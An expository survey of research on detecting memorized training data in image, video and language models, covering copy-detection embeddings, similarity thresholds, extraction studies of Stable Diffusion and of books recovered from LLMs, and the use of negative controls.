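A robot that copies a stored movement produces numbers close to the stored ones, but an image generator can copy a photograph and still change nearly every pixel by cropping it, mirroring it or shifting its colours. Researchers therefore rely on *copy detection*, which is deciding whether one image derives from another despite such edits. They have used it to measure how often a generator's output contains a copy and how many training images an extensive search can recover.

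### Why pixel distance fails

For two images a and b, each with d colour values between 0 and 1, the pixel distance is

ℓ₂(a, b) = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

The distance between two images is 0 if they are identical and 1 at most. Brightening every pixel value by 0.1 puts a copy at a distance of 0.1 from its original. Shifting a chessboard pattern sideways by one square swaps black and white everywhere, so the distance is 1. Unrelated images can be much closer together if both are plain. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for copies in the output of generators trained on CIFAR-10. With a strict distance limit of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes.

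### An embedding that ignores edits

In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained an embedding called SSCD to recognize banned pictures that people alter and upload again. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same original picture, so two tourists' photographs of the same tower are not copies.

During training, a program makes two edited versions of every image in a batch. It crops, flips, blurs and recolours them, adds text or emoji, and sometimes pastes part of one image into another. The network turns each version into an embedding of 512 numbers. If versions i and j come from the same image and their embeddings have similarity sᵢⱼ, the loss for that pair is

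−log( exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ), summed over every version k except i

with τ set to 0.05. At that setting, a lead of 0.2 in similarity counts for a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The network can make the loss small only by giving i and j nearly the same embedding, whatever the edits, and keeping the other images away.

A second term in the loss penalizes placing unrelated images close together in the embedding. A copy detector should separate images of different cats, which an embedding for classification should group together. Giving this term a large weight raised the score on a copy-detection test from 33.0 to 50.4 out of 100 but made the embedding worse for classification.

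Whether a search finds anything can depend on the embedding it uses. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues tested ten embeddings on several kinds of picture in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). When an object or background from one photograph reappeared in another, SSCD scored 67.0 out of 100 and CLIP 20.4, although CLIP was better at recognizing landmarks. The average CLIP similarities that Deng and colleagues reported for their Drifting Model may therefore be weak evidence about partial copies.

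### Setting the threshold

An investigator chooses a similarity threshold by testing it on pairs of images already known to be copies or not. Pizzi's group used DISC2021, which has a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are altered copies of a reference. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more heavily edited copies.

A threshold that works on a test such as DISC2021 can fail on a generator's output, because copies are much rarer there. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 0.5% of other images. On DISC2021, it would flag 9,000 copies and 200 other images, so 98% of the flagged images would be copies. If only one generated image in 1,000 is a copy, 50,000 generated images contain 50 copies. The same threshold would flag 45 of them and about 250 other images, so only 15% of the flagged images would be copies.

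Pizzi and colleagues say that precise matching often needs a second check of each candidate. They also improved their result from 61.5 to 72.5 by subtracting, from each similarity score, the query's average similarity to its closest neighbours in a set of background images. This removes the advantage a plain picture gets from resembling many others.

### How often Stable Diffusion's output matched a training image

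Somepalli and colleagues applied SSCD to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from written prompts. Its developers trained it on LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. The researchers drew 9,000 random images from a 12-million-image part of LAION, used each caption once as a prompt, and searched the same 12 million images for the closest match to each output.

About 170 of the 9,000 outputs (1.88%) had a similarity above 0.5. Many of these contained copied material, though sometimes only a background or a piece of furniture. No output matched the image whose caption was used as its prompt, so comparing each output only with that image would have found no copying.

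Stock phrases explain some of the copying. One phrase common in the titles of wall-art listings produced the same sofa in about 20% of outputs, whatever artwork the rest of the prompt described. The model had learned to associate the phrase with a picture that many sellers used, and a new prompt containing the phrase could make it reproduce the picture.

The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so it must have missed copies of images in the rest. But the 1.88% also includes every false match that scored above 0.5, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

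Captions from the training data may also produce more copies than ordinary prompts do. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, therefore ran 100,000 prompts from real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared the outputs with about 400 million training images, and about 1,200 outputs (1.2%) scored above 0.5. This rate is lower than the earlier 1.88%, but it doesn't show that the newer version copied less, because the prompts and the size of the search also changed.

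### How many training images a search could recover

*Training-data extraction* means recovering training examples from a model's outputs. Nasr and colleagues chose prompts they expected to produce copies, rather than typical prompts. They used CLIP to find the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all.

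The researchers then compared the 500 pictures generated from each caption with one another. A generator starts from random noise, so the same caption normally gives a different picture each time, and near-identical results suggest a stored image. The researchers flagged a caption if at least ten of its pictures all resembled each other. Many pictures looked alike only because they had grey backgrounds, so the researchers cut each one into 16 tiles and measured how far apart two pictures were by their least similar pair of matching tiles.

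Finally, they checked the flagged pictures against the training images. The distance rule, with a limit of 0.15, identified 94 recovered training images. Inspecting the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye brought the total to 109, although the paper says inspection added 13, which would make 107. Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs of people, 17% were products and 14% were logos or posters.

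Checking whether outputs agree can miss a copy that appears only occasionally. If a caption yields the copy 1% of the time, 500 attempts give five copies on average, and the chance of getting at least ten is about 3%. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) found some copied pictures that had appeared fewer than ten times, including some that had appeared only once.

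### A distance rule that adapts to the neighbourhood

The CIFAR-10 generators in the same study took no prompts, so the researchers compared their output directly with the training set. To get rid of the blue skies, they divided the distance to the closest training image by half the average distance to the 50 closest:

adjusted distance = d₁ / (0.5 × average of d₁ to d₅₀)

Suppose a generated image of a sky is 0.06 from its nearest training image and 0.065 from each of the next 49. Its adjusted distance is about 1.8. A generated image of a car that is 0.07 from its nearest training image and 0.2 from each of the next 49 has an adjusted distance of about 0.7. The rule therefore ranks the car as more likely to be a copy, although its raw distance is larger.

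Using the average also makes the test less sensitive to duplicates than the ratio of the distances to the first and second neighbours. If the training set contains the car twice, that ratio jumps from 0.35 to 1. The adjusted distance hardly changes, although it would also fail for an image with 50 near-duplicates.

The search recovered 1,280 different training images, or roughly 2.5% of CIFAR-10, from about a million outputs of 16 diffusion models. The researchers also ran it on a million outputs from each of several ready-made generators, recovering 301 images from one diffusion model and 150 from StyleGAN-ADA, an older type of generator with the same FID quality score. Because the search was the same, this difference is easier to interpret than differences between results from separate papers.

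### Two different rates

The share of outputs that are copies depends on the prompts people type, while the number of recoverable training images depends on what the model has stored and how hard the investigator looks. One generator might have stored only one training image, a famous poster, and reproduce it in 1% of its ordinary outputs. Another might have stored 10,000 private photographs, each of which appears only in response to its exact caption. The second generator would be much worse for privacy, even though its copying rate in ordinary use could be close to zero.

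Yarkoni and colleagues list their results beside earlier ones, including Webster's. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), Webster found candidates with far less computation than Nasr's group used.

| Study | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Copies reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues, 2022 | 9,000 captions | 1 | 170 outputs |
| Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 captions | 500 | 109 training images |
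| Webster | 30,000 captions | 500 | 153 images |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 product phrases | about 100 | 67 templates |

Yarkoni's group takes the table as evidence that their method finds productive prompts more accurately. But the last column counts different things in different rows. A template is a repeated layout that can appear with many designs, and Somepalli's 170 outputs may include several copies of the same training image.

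The 350,000 captions in Nasr's test came from the most duplicated training images, so the 109 images recovered don't give a rate for the whole training set. When the researchers tried the 10,000 most unusual images, they recovered none from Stable Diffusion. The 109 is better read as a minimum, since another search might find more. From Imagen, a Google generator, they recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images and 3 of 500 unusual images that occurred only once in training.

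### What duplicates do

Webster and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, estimated that about 700 million images in that collection, a third of the total, are duplicates. A model trains on a duplicated image more often than on the others. This imbalance matters more than the number of copies. If every image occurred 1,000 times and the number of training updates stayed the same, the resulting model would be no different.

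In a small experiment reported in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained diffusion models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found more copying after more passes over the data. Two models trained for 100,000 updates produced 2 and 6 copies among 500 outputs, while a third, trained for 300,000 updates, produced 24.

Most of the images that Nasr's group recovered from Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in the training data. That figure overstates how much duplication is necessary for copying, because the group looked only for copies of duplicated images. In a cleaner test on CIFAR-10, removing 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 images and retraining the model only reduced the number of recovered images from 1,280 to 986.

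Duplicates also affect the share of outputs that are copies. In the 2022 study, training images that matched an output with a similarity score above 0.5 occurred 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random training image. But when weaker matches were included, the outputs' closest training images occurred 3.1 times on average.

Captions help explain why duplication predicts copying so imperfectly. In 2023, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images and recorded the 95th percentile of the outputs' similarity scores. It was 0.638 without duplicates. It rose to 0.663 when they made some images five times as frequent and kept their captions, but fell to 0.576 when they varied the captions of each duplicated image. The researchers compare a caption to a key that retrieves one image from memory, with each key becoming less effective when an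 image has many.

Removing duplicates before training therefore reduces copying but does not eliminate it. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on a de-duplicated set and produced almost no copies of the large clusters that its predecessor had reproduced, but it still gave matches for 1.2% of real users' prompts. *Safer Prompts* (2025) found that 67 of 5,000 outputs from Stable Diffusion 2, prompted with LAION captions, had a similarity above 0.85.

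Ordinary de-duplication also misses pictures that are only partly the same. Print-on-demand shops paste thousands of designs onto one stock photograph of a T-shirt or a rug, so the generator trains repeatedly on the same person or living room. Webster called the generator's copies of these photographs "template verbatims" and found them in newer systems with de-duplicated training data. Yarkoni's group collected 108 phrases from shop categories, without using the training set, and 43 of them made Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce at least one template. Some templates contained the face of a real person not mentioned in the prompt.

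### False alarms

SSCD also produces false matches. Somepalli's group published examples from the search with real users' prompts, and many involved simple textures, a shared style or animated pictures. They suggest that SSCD learned mostly from real photographs and may do worse on other kinds of image. In the same paper, they found that simple training images tend to be more similar to generated ones (a correlation of about −0.3 between complexity and similarity), and they conclude that generators memorize simple images more easily. Since SSCD makes mistakes on simple images, some of that correlation may come from false matches.

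Common subjects can also produce misleadingly high similarities. On a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the highest similarities, up to about 0.65, were for theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas, whose photographs also resemble one another. The researchers found no exact copies when they looked. SSCD can also be unreliable on logos. It tends to ignore text, and its developers warn that it is imprecise on images made entirely of words, as many logos are.

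A threshold for one kind of image may not suit another. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) used 0.85 because all photographs of embryos look alike. Thresholds also differ among studies of Stable Diffusion. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) counts a prompt as memorized if any one of 20 outputs scores above 0.7. That threshold is stricter than 0.5, but generating 20 outputs makes it easier for a prompt to meet. A prompt that yields a copy 2% of the time has a 33% chance of being counted as memorized.

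SSCD is also a poor measure of how much of an image is copied. For *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025), researchers replaced a quarter or half of each picture with patches from another. SSCD scores for these pairs varied widely, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the picture is copied.

Majhi and Bagchi measured false alarms with a control group. They used 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to have memorized and 2,365 that it had not, and compared each image with pictures generated from its caption.

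One method checks whether the generated pictures resemble the captioned image more than they resemble random images, but it wrongly flagged 596 of the controls, about a quarter. A picture generated from a caption about a lighthouse will look more like the captioned lighthouse than like a random photograph, even if the generator has copied nothing. When Majhi and Bagchi instead ranked each image's score among the controls' scores, they could identify 36 of the 61 images as memorized while keeping the expected share of false discoveries below 5%.

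Both of these methods test one named image at a time. A search through a whole training set makes millions of comparisons for every output, so even very rare false matches add up. If one unrelated pair in a billion scored above 0.5, a search of 12 million images would give a false match for about 1.2% of outputs. An investigator could measure the actual false-match rate by running the same search on photographs taken after the training data were collected, since any matches would be false. The investigator should then compare the generator's match rate with that rate.

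### Newer image and video generators

The figures of 1.88% and 109 images describe software from 2022. For Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that the developers used SSCD to find and remove duplicates before training. Two groups later tested Stable Diffusion 3 with 500 prompts that had made the first version reproduce training images. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) found that 39 of the prompts gave a similarity above 0.3, and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) found 32. That threshold is low compared with the one in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024), where prompts in the same kind of list had to give a similarity above 0.7 on the original model.

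Stable Diffusion 3 no longer reproduces most of the images that the older model copied. It may reproduce others that this test missed, because the list contains only prompts that led an older model to copy. Measuring what Stable Diffusion 3 has memorized would require a new search of its training data, and both papers leave a systematic study to future work.

Image generators that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, can also reproduce their training images. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) tested such models by giving them the beginning of a training image and checking whether they completed it. This method recovered 698 images from VAR-d30, the largest version of one model, and fewer from two others. These counts measure what a well-informed investigator can recover, but not how often an ordinary user would get a copy.

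*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) set its similarity threshold so that 1% of human artworks would exceed it when compared with other artworks in the same style. For both models tested, fewer than 1% of the generated pictures exceeded it, which is evidence against widespread copying. But 1% of the roughly 2,500 pictures per model is about 25, so each model could have made a handful of real copies without exceeding the human rate.

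A video generator can copy motion separately from the appearance of a scene. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) measured the two separately and recovered training material from several video generators, using 500 prompts chosen for that purpose. In a controlled experiment, *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) trained the video model CogVideoX-2b on single clips. The model's output at first loosely resembled the training clip and later reproduced it. Neither result shows how often video generators copy training material in ordinary use.

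*VidLeaks* (2026) tests whether a particular video was in a video generator's training set. If it was, repeated outputs for the same prompt tend to vary less. A positive result can show that the developers used the video even if the generator never reproduces it.

### Generators with secret training data

Nobody outside the companies that run closed generators such as Midjourney and Imagen can do the full comparison, because the training images are not available to search. Nasr's team included Google employees, so it could check the 23 images it recovered from Imagen, but it couldn't publish them as examples.

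Outsiders can still find individual copies. Webster recovered training images from version 4 of Midjourney, and Yarkoni's group used an image search engine to trace copied elements in Stable Diffusion's output to shop websites. If a detailed generated picture matches a photograph that was online before the model existed, the model probably copied it.

Repetition alone is weaker evidence of copying. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) analysed more than 750,000 Midjourney pictures and found groups of similar ones from unrelated prompts. These could be copies of a training image or the generator's default output for words it can't interpret. Without the training set, an outsider can't tell which, or calculate how many training images are recoverable. A web search that finds no original doesn't rule out copying, since the original may be in a licensed or private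 collection.

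## Text that language models share with their training data

Copies are easier to find in text than in pictures, because a language model that copies a sentence often reproduces its exact words. Software can find an exact match in seconds, even among trillions of words. It is harder to tell whether a match shows copying, because even people who have copied nothing write phrases that already exist somewhere on the web.

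### What counts as a neighbour

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The simplest way to define a generated passage's nearest neighbour is as the training document that shares the longest unbroken run of tokens with it. This definition needs no similarity threshold, but a single changed word splits the run. If a model copies a 40-word sentence but changes the 20th word, the longest match is only 20 words.

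Renamed variables have the same effect in code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that an exact-match tool did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. With pieces of more than 15 tokens, renaming left only short fragments that many files share, and the tool no longer ranked the true source first.

Approximate matching tolerates such changes. A common measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one passage into the other. The altered 40-word sentence is one substitution away from its source. An investigator can also search by embedding, as Lewis and colleagues did for questions, to find passages with a similar meaning even if they share few words. But two independent reports of the same football match may have very similar embeddings, so a close embedding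 is weak evidence of copying.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading through the whole training set for every output would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, instead used a *suffix array*, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the words that start there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
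- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other in the list. To count "the", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it. Each search repeatedly halves the list, so searching a trillion entries takes only about 40 steps. The researchers built indexes covering 5 trillion tokens in total. Counting a phrase in one collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index intended for even larger collections.

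*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of index to trace the answers of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. To find the longest match that starts at a given word, the program looks up all the text from that word to the end of the answer. The list almost never contains all of it, but one of the two entries next to where it would fit shares the longest opening with it. In the list above, "the mat was red" would come just after "the mat", which shares its first two words. The program therefore needs only one lookup per starting point, and it searched 4.6 trillion tokens for a typical answer in about 4.5 seconds.

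Most of the matches are short and uninteresting, so the program multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. These matches tend to be long or contain unusual words. Its designers warn that a matching document is not necessarily the cause of the output. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the program found the same words in training documents. OLMo could equally have learned the date from other pages that worded it differently.

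### How much people's writing matches the web

Short matches with other text are common in human writing. Liu, Min and colleagues compared held-out documents, mostly by human authors, with 360 billion tokens of other text, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the held-out ones. At the median position, the previous six tokens appeared in sequence somewhere in the other text. A six-token match between a model's output and a collection of this size is therefore not a sign of retrieval. McCoy and colleagues also used held-out human text as a reference when measuring the novelty of a model's writing in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021).

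Held-out documents may differ from a model's output in subject and style. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared chatbots with people on the same tasks. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post or a tutorial. The companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022 instead.

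Their *overlap rate* is the share of a text's characters that lie in a run of at least 50 characters (about nine words) that appears exactly in the web text. If a model repeated a phrase from its prompt, they subtracted the phrase's length from the length of the match. For comparison with human writing, they used short stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ended.

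The models' average overlap rates ranged from about 7% to 15%. The median for people was zero on all three tasks, while the models' medians were as high as 7.5%. People's average for film reviews was also above 7%, but this came from plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80%, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied other websites. Human text used for comparison can also contain copying, so an investigator should check the texts with the most overlap and report medians as well as averages.

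The gap between models and people is good evidence that these models reuse existing wording more than people do, but some of it may come from style. People explaining on Reddit why the sky is blue tend to write casually and choose words that an editor would change, while chatbots tend to write like textbooks. Conventional sentences would match the web more often even if the model composed each one itself. Overlap also depends on the type of task. Explanatory writing had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. Comparing a model's encyclopedia articles with people's short stories would therefore make any model seem to copy more than people do.

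To separate memory from style, Aerni and colleagues asked the models to write news articles about real events from before and after their training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Style should be about the same in both cases, so memory of the earlier coverage probably contributed. But the web collection could contain reports of the earlier events and none of the later ones. A journalist who wrote about both with the correct names and quotations would then also match the collection more often on the earlier events. Giving journalists the same assignments would show how much of the difference this explains.

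Long matches are much rarer than short ones and harder to explain by style. About 2.5% of the models' texts contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. One model reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. When the researchers instructed the models to avoid existing text, the average overlap rate of the Llama 3.1 models fell from about 16% to about 6%, but some models still produced matches of 600 to 700 characters. The instruction probably changed mainly the models' style, which would reduce short matches more than long ones.

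### Stock phrases, quotations and licences

Even a long match can be weak evidence of where a model got the text. One 50-character match that Aerni and colleagues found was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Many people could write this without having read any particular page, because each word makes the next one easy to guess. Another match of about the same length, "they had to be very careful not to let the German", is better evidence of memorization because it occurred on only a handful of pages.

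An accurate quotation repeats existing text. If a model or a journalist quotes a politician's speech accurately, the quotation will match every news report that contains the same words. Wrong attributions are more revealing. The models often quoted someone correctly but gave the wrong source or none.

Programmers paste the same software licence into thousands of files. A model that reproduces the licence has memorized it, but it need not have retrieved it from any one file, and it would still reproduce the licence if the file that a search returns were deleted. Licences and other standard text are common among the passages that models can complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that they made up many of the training documents that a small OLMo model could continue word for word. An extraction study that counts such text together with novels and private emails will therefore exaggerate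 how much distinctive text a model can reproduce.

### Continuing a passage from the training set

Aerni and colleagues studied ordinary use, but most earlier researchers tested what a determined investigator could recover. Carlini's group recovered long passages from a language model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). Researchers later settled on a test for models with known training data. They give the model the beginning of a training passage and count the passage as extracted if the model continues it word for word, usually for 50 tokens.

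Carlini, Lee and colleagues used this kind of test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) and found that memorization increased with model size, the number of times a passage occurred in training, and prompt length. All three relationships were log-linear, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of memorization. Nasr's group then recovered training text from commercial chatbots in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Aerni and colleagues write that the extra training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant stops most simple attempts at extraction, but that Nasr's group still recovered large amounts of text.

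These studies mostly report averages over a whole training set, which can hide large differences between works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization separately for each book. They tested 14 models with publicly available weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training.

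Instead of generating text many times, they calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly, given the 50 tokens before them:

p = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prompt, tokens 1 to 49)

This number, p, is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of every token. If each token has a probability of 50%, p is less than one in a quadrillion, and at 90% per token it is still only about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, and repeated the calculation every ten characters through the whole book. A book's *coverage* is the share of its characters in at least one extracted 50-token continuation.

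The table shows the coverage of two novels in three models, with stricter limits of 1% and 50% on p.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, although it had memorized a few books almost completely. Given the first few words of the first *Harry Potter* book, it generated nearly the whole book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992 out of 1. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most of the 200 books. The researchers chose half of the books by hand, including many popular ones, so the sample doesn't show what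 share of all books a model has memorized.

Even when coverage is high, a user usually couldn't get the book from the model without already having much of it, because each calculation supplies the real text that comes before the passage. Coverage can also be low for a book the model has memorized if the prompts are short. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

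*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports similar tests on four commercial models from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The researchers checked whether a model could roughly continue a phrase from the start of a book and, if so, repeatedly asked it for more. Extraction didn't always succeed. For each model, the researchers chose the settings that recovered the most text, so their results don't show how often an ordinary user would receive a passage from a book.

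### Testing the test on unseen books

A long exact continuation would be weak evidence of memorization if models could also produce one for books they had never seen. Cooper and colleagues checked for this possibility with *negative controls*, in which they applied the same procedure to text the model can't have memorized. These controls serve the same purpose as the held-out reference for image generators.

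One control used Phi 4, which its developers did not train on whole copyrighted books. For Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the procedure registered extraction in only four small areas. These contained widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The other control tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training data ended. In one of these books, a 2025 novel, only the copyright notice and popular quotations registered. For every other passage, p was at least a trillion times smaller than the 0.1% limit.

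These controls make chance a very poor explanation for the results on *Harry Potter*. They also show that 0.1% is stricter than necessary for ordinary prose, so the procedure probably misses some memorized text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes setting the limit from the controls. Suppose an investigator has 999 passages that closely resemble the candidate passage and that the model never saw. If it never saw the candidate either, the candidate has a 1% chance of being among the ten most probable of the 1,000. The investigator can therefore choose a false-alarm rate in advance.

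Exceeding this limit is evidence that the model has memorized a passage, but the passage's probability may still be so small that nobody would ever see the model produce it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* therefore also requires that the model be able to generate the passage within a realistic number of attempts, which is evidence that a user could obtain it.

The control text has to be similar to the text under test. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used how well a model predicted each text to distinguish twelve famous sentences in its training data from control text outside it. The method scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect, when the control text was the same sentences with one word changed, and 0.94 when it was newly written modern prose. The second score may be higher only because the model found modern prose harder to predict than older literary English.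 With only twelve sentences, the difference could also be chance.

Controls are especially important for measures that count short matches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes a study that trained models further on novels by Haruki Murakami and then measured how much text by other authors they reproduced. The study repeated the experiment with synthetic training text and reported almost no extraction. According to the critique, one measure of overlap was still high for all three models, even though GPT-4o produced virtually no long exact passages. The critique also points out that this experiment changed only the additional training text, while a proper negative control would also have tested books absent from the original training data.

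Such books can be hard to find, because a passage may be on the web even if the book isn't. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) acknowledges that researchers often can't be certain that a model never saw a passage, but recommends running the best controls available. Books published after training are the safest choice, except for any quotations and standard notices they contain.

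### Completing passages that filters had removed

If a model produces a passage by retrieving it from its training data, retraining the model without that passage should stop the model from producing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. For every training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages.

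The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them. With a stricter filter, which also removed text that shared any run of five tokens with one of the passages, it could still complete about 1%.

Near-duplicates explain much of the 40%. The researchers randomly chose a few of the remaining passages, searched the training data for similar text, and found a near-duplicate of every one. An exact-match filter would miss a copy with a different punctuation mark, for example, but the model could still learn nearly the whole passage from it.

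The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Two control learners could also complete more of them: a model trained on a separate part of the web, and GPT-2 XL, an older model with different training data. If a model can complete a passage it never trained on, completing that passage isn't evidence of retrieval.

In another experiment, the researchers took a text too recent for the models to have seen and made as many as 2,000 damaged copies of it. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After further training on the damaged copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original text. A search of the training data for long exact matches would have found nothing, although the copies together contained the whole text.

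Exact matching can therefore find a match for a stock phrase that the model did not retrieve, and it can miss the source of a passage that the model memorized. For this reason, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend measures of overlap that go beyond exact runs of tokens.

Their results don't undermine the evidence from whole books. A model that continues 25 tokens of a numbered list may only be following a pattern, but no pattern would let it continue *Harry Potter* for hundreds of pages. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that an extraction claim is always relative to a procedure and a baseline, so one procedure's failure doesn't refute a calibrated result from another. Both positions are reasonable. A calibrated test can show that a model has memorized a passage, but not which copy it learned the passage from.

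### Agreement on the next word

An investigator can also compare a language model with a lookup at every token, not only where there is a long match. Liu, Min and colleagues built a lookup that finds the longest run of the most recent tokens that occurs anywhere in its stored text. It then gives each token that followed that run a probability equal to its share of the continuations. On the held-out documents, the lookup gave the actual next token a probability above 50% for 47% of tokens. When at least 15 previous tokens matched, that figure rose to more than 75%.

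The people who wrote these documents hadn't looked anything up in the store, so 47% is roughly the agreement to expect without retrieval from it. Text generated by language models had a similar level of agreement overall, but the level depends on how the model chooses its words. Always taking the most probable token led to longer matches than those found in people's writing.

Adding the lookup's predictions to GPT-J's, which was trained on the same collection of text, brought them 10% to 12% closer to perfect prediction on a standard measure of error. If GPT-J could already use this lookup wherever it helped, adding it should have made little difference. GPT-J therefore doesn't work like a complete index of its training data, though it may have memorized many passages.

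*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares a *transformer*, the usual type of language model, with rules based on counts of *n-grams*, which are short sequences of tokens. Each rule keeps some of the recent tokens, ignores others, and may allow any token in certain positions. For the context "she loved to", one rule keeps all three words and another keeps only "loved to". If "loved to" appears 1,000 times in the training data and is followed by "play" 300 of those times, the second rule gives "play" a probability of 30%.

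Nguyen trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 generated. For each of about 22,000 tokens in 100 new stories, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model had the same top prediction. The table shows how often they did.

| Most recent tokens used | Best of all rules | Best of the rules that keep every recent token | One fixed rule |
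|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 52.2% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 61.5% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 65.6% | 56.7% |

The fixed rule uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to the limit, that occurs in the training data. A slightly different way of choosing the closest rule raised the best result to 79%. A larger model trained on Wikipedia reached 68%.

Choosing the rule after seeing the model's prediction makes agreement more likely. The last two columns use the same kind of rule, but one allows a different context length for each token, which alone adds about 9 points at a limit of seven tokens. The full set contains 378 rules. Nguyen acknowledges that the rules describe the model's predictions without explaining them, since his method can't determine in advance which rule will fit.

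Even 100% agreement with one fixed rule wouldn't show that the model stores the training text. A count of what follows "loved to" combines many different stories, so it is a general pattern rather than a stored answer. A model that has learned how children's stories work should also predict "play". As with image classifiers, the rule and the model can agree because both are good predictors. An investigator would need to measure how often the same rules agree with a control learner trained on different stories. That rate would show how much agreement comes from the language of children's stories in general, and any agreement above it would have to come from the particular stories used for training.

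Transformers may also be poor at storing arbitrary tables of counts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that they do worse than simple counting when the probabilities of the next symbol follow no pattern. This makes it less likely that Nguyen's model matched the rules by storing a separate count for every phrase.

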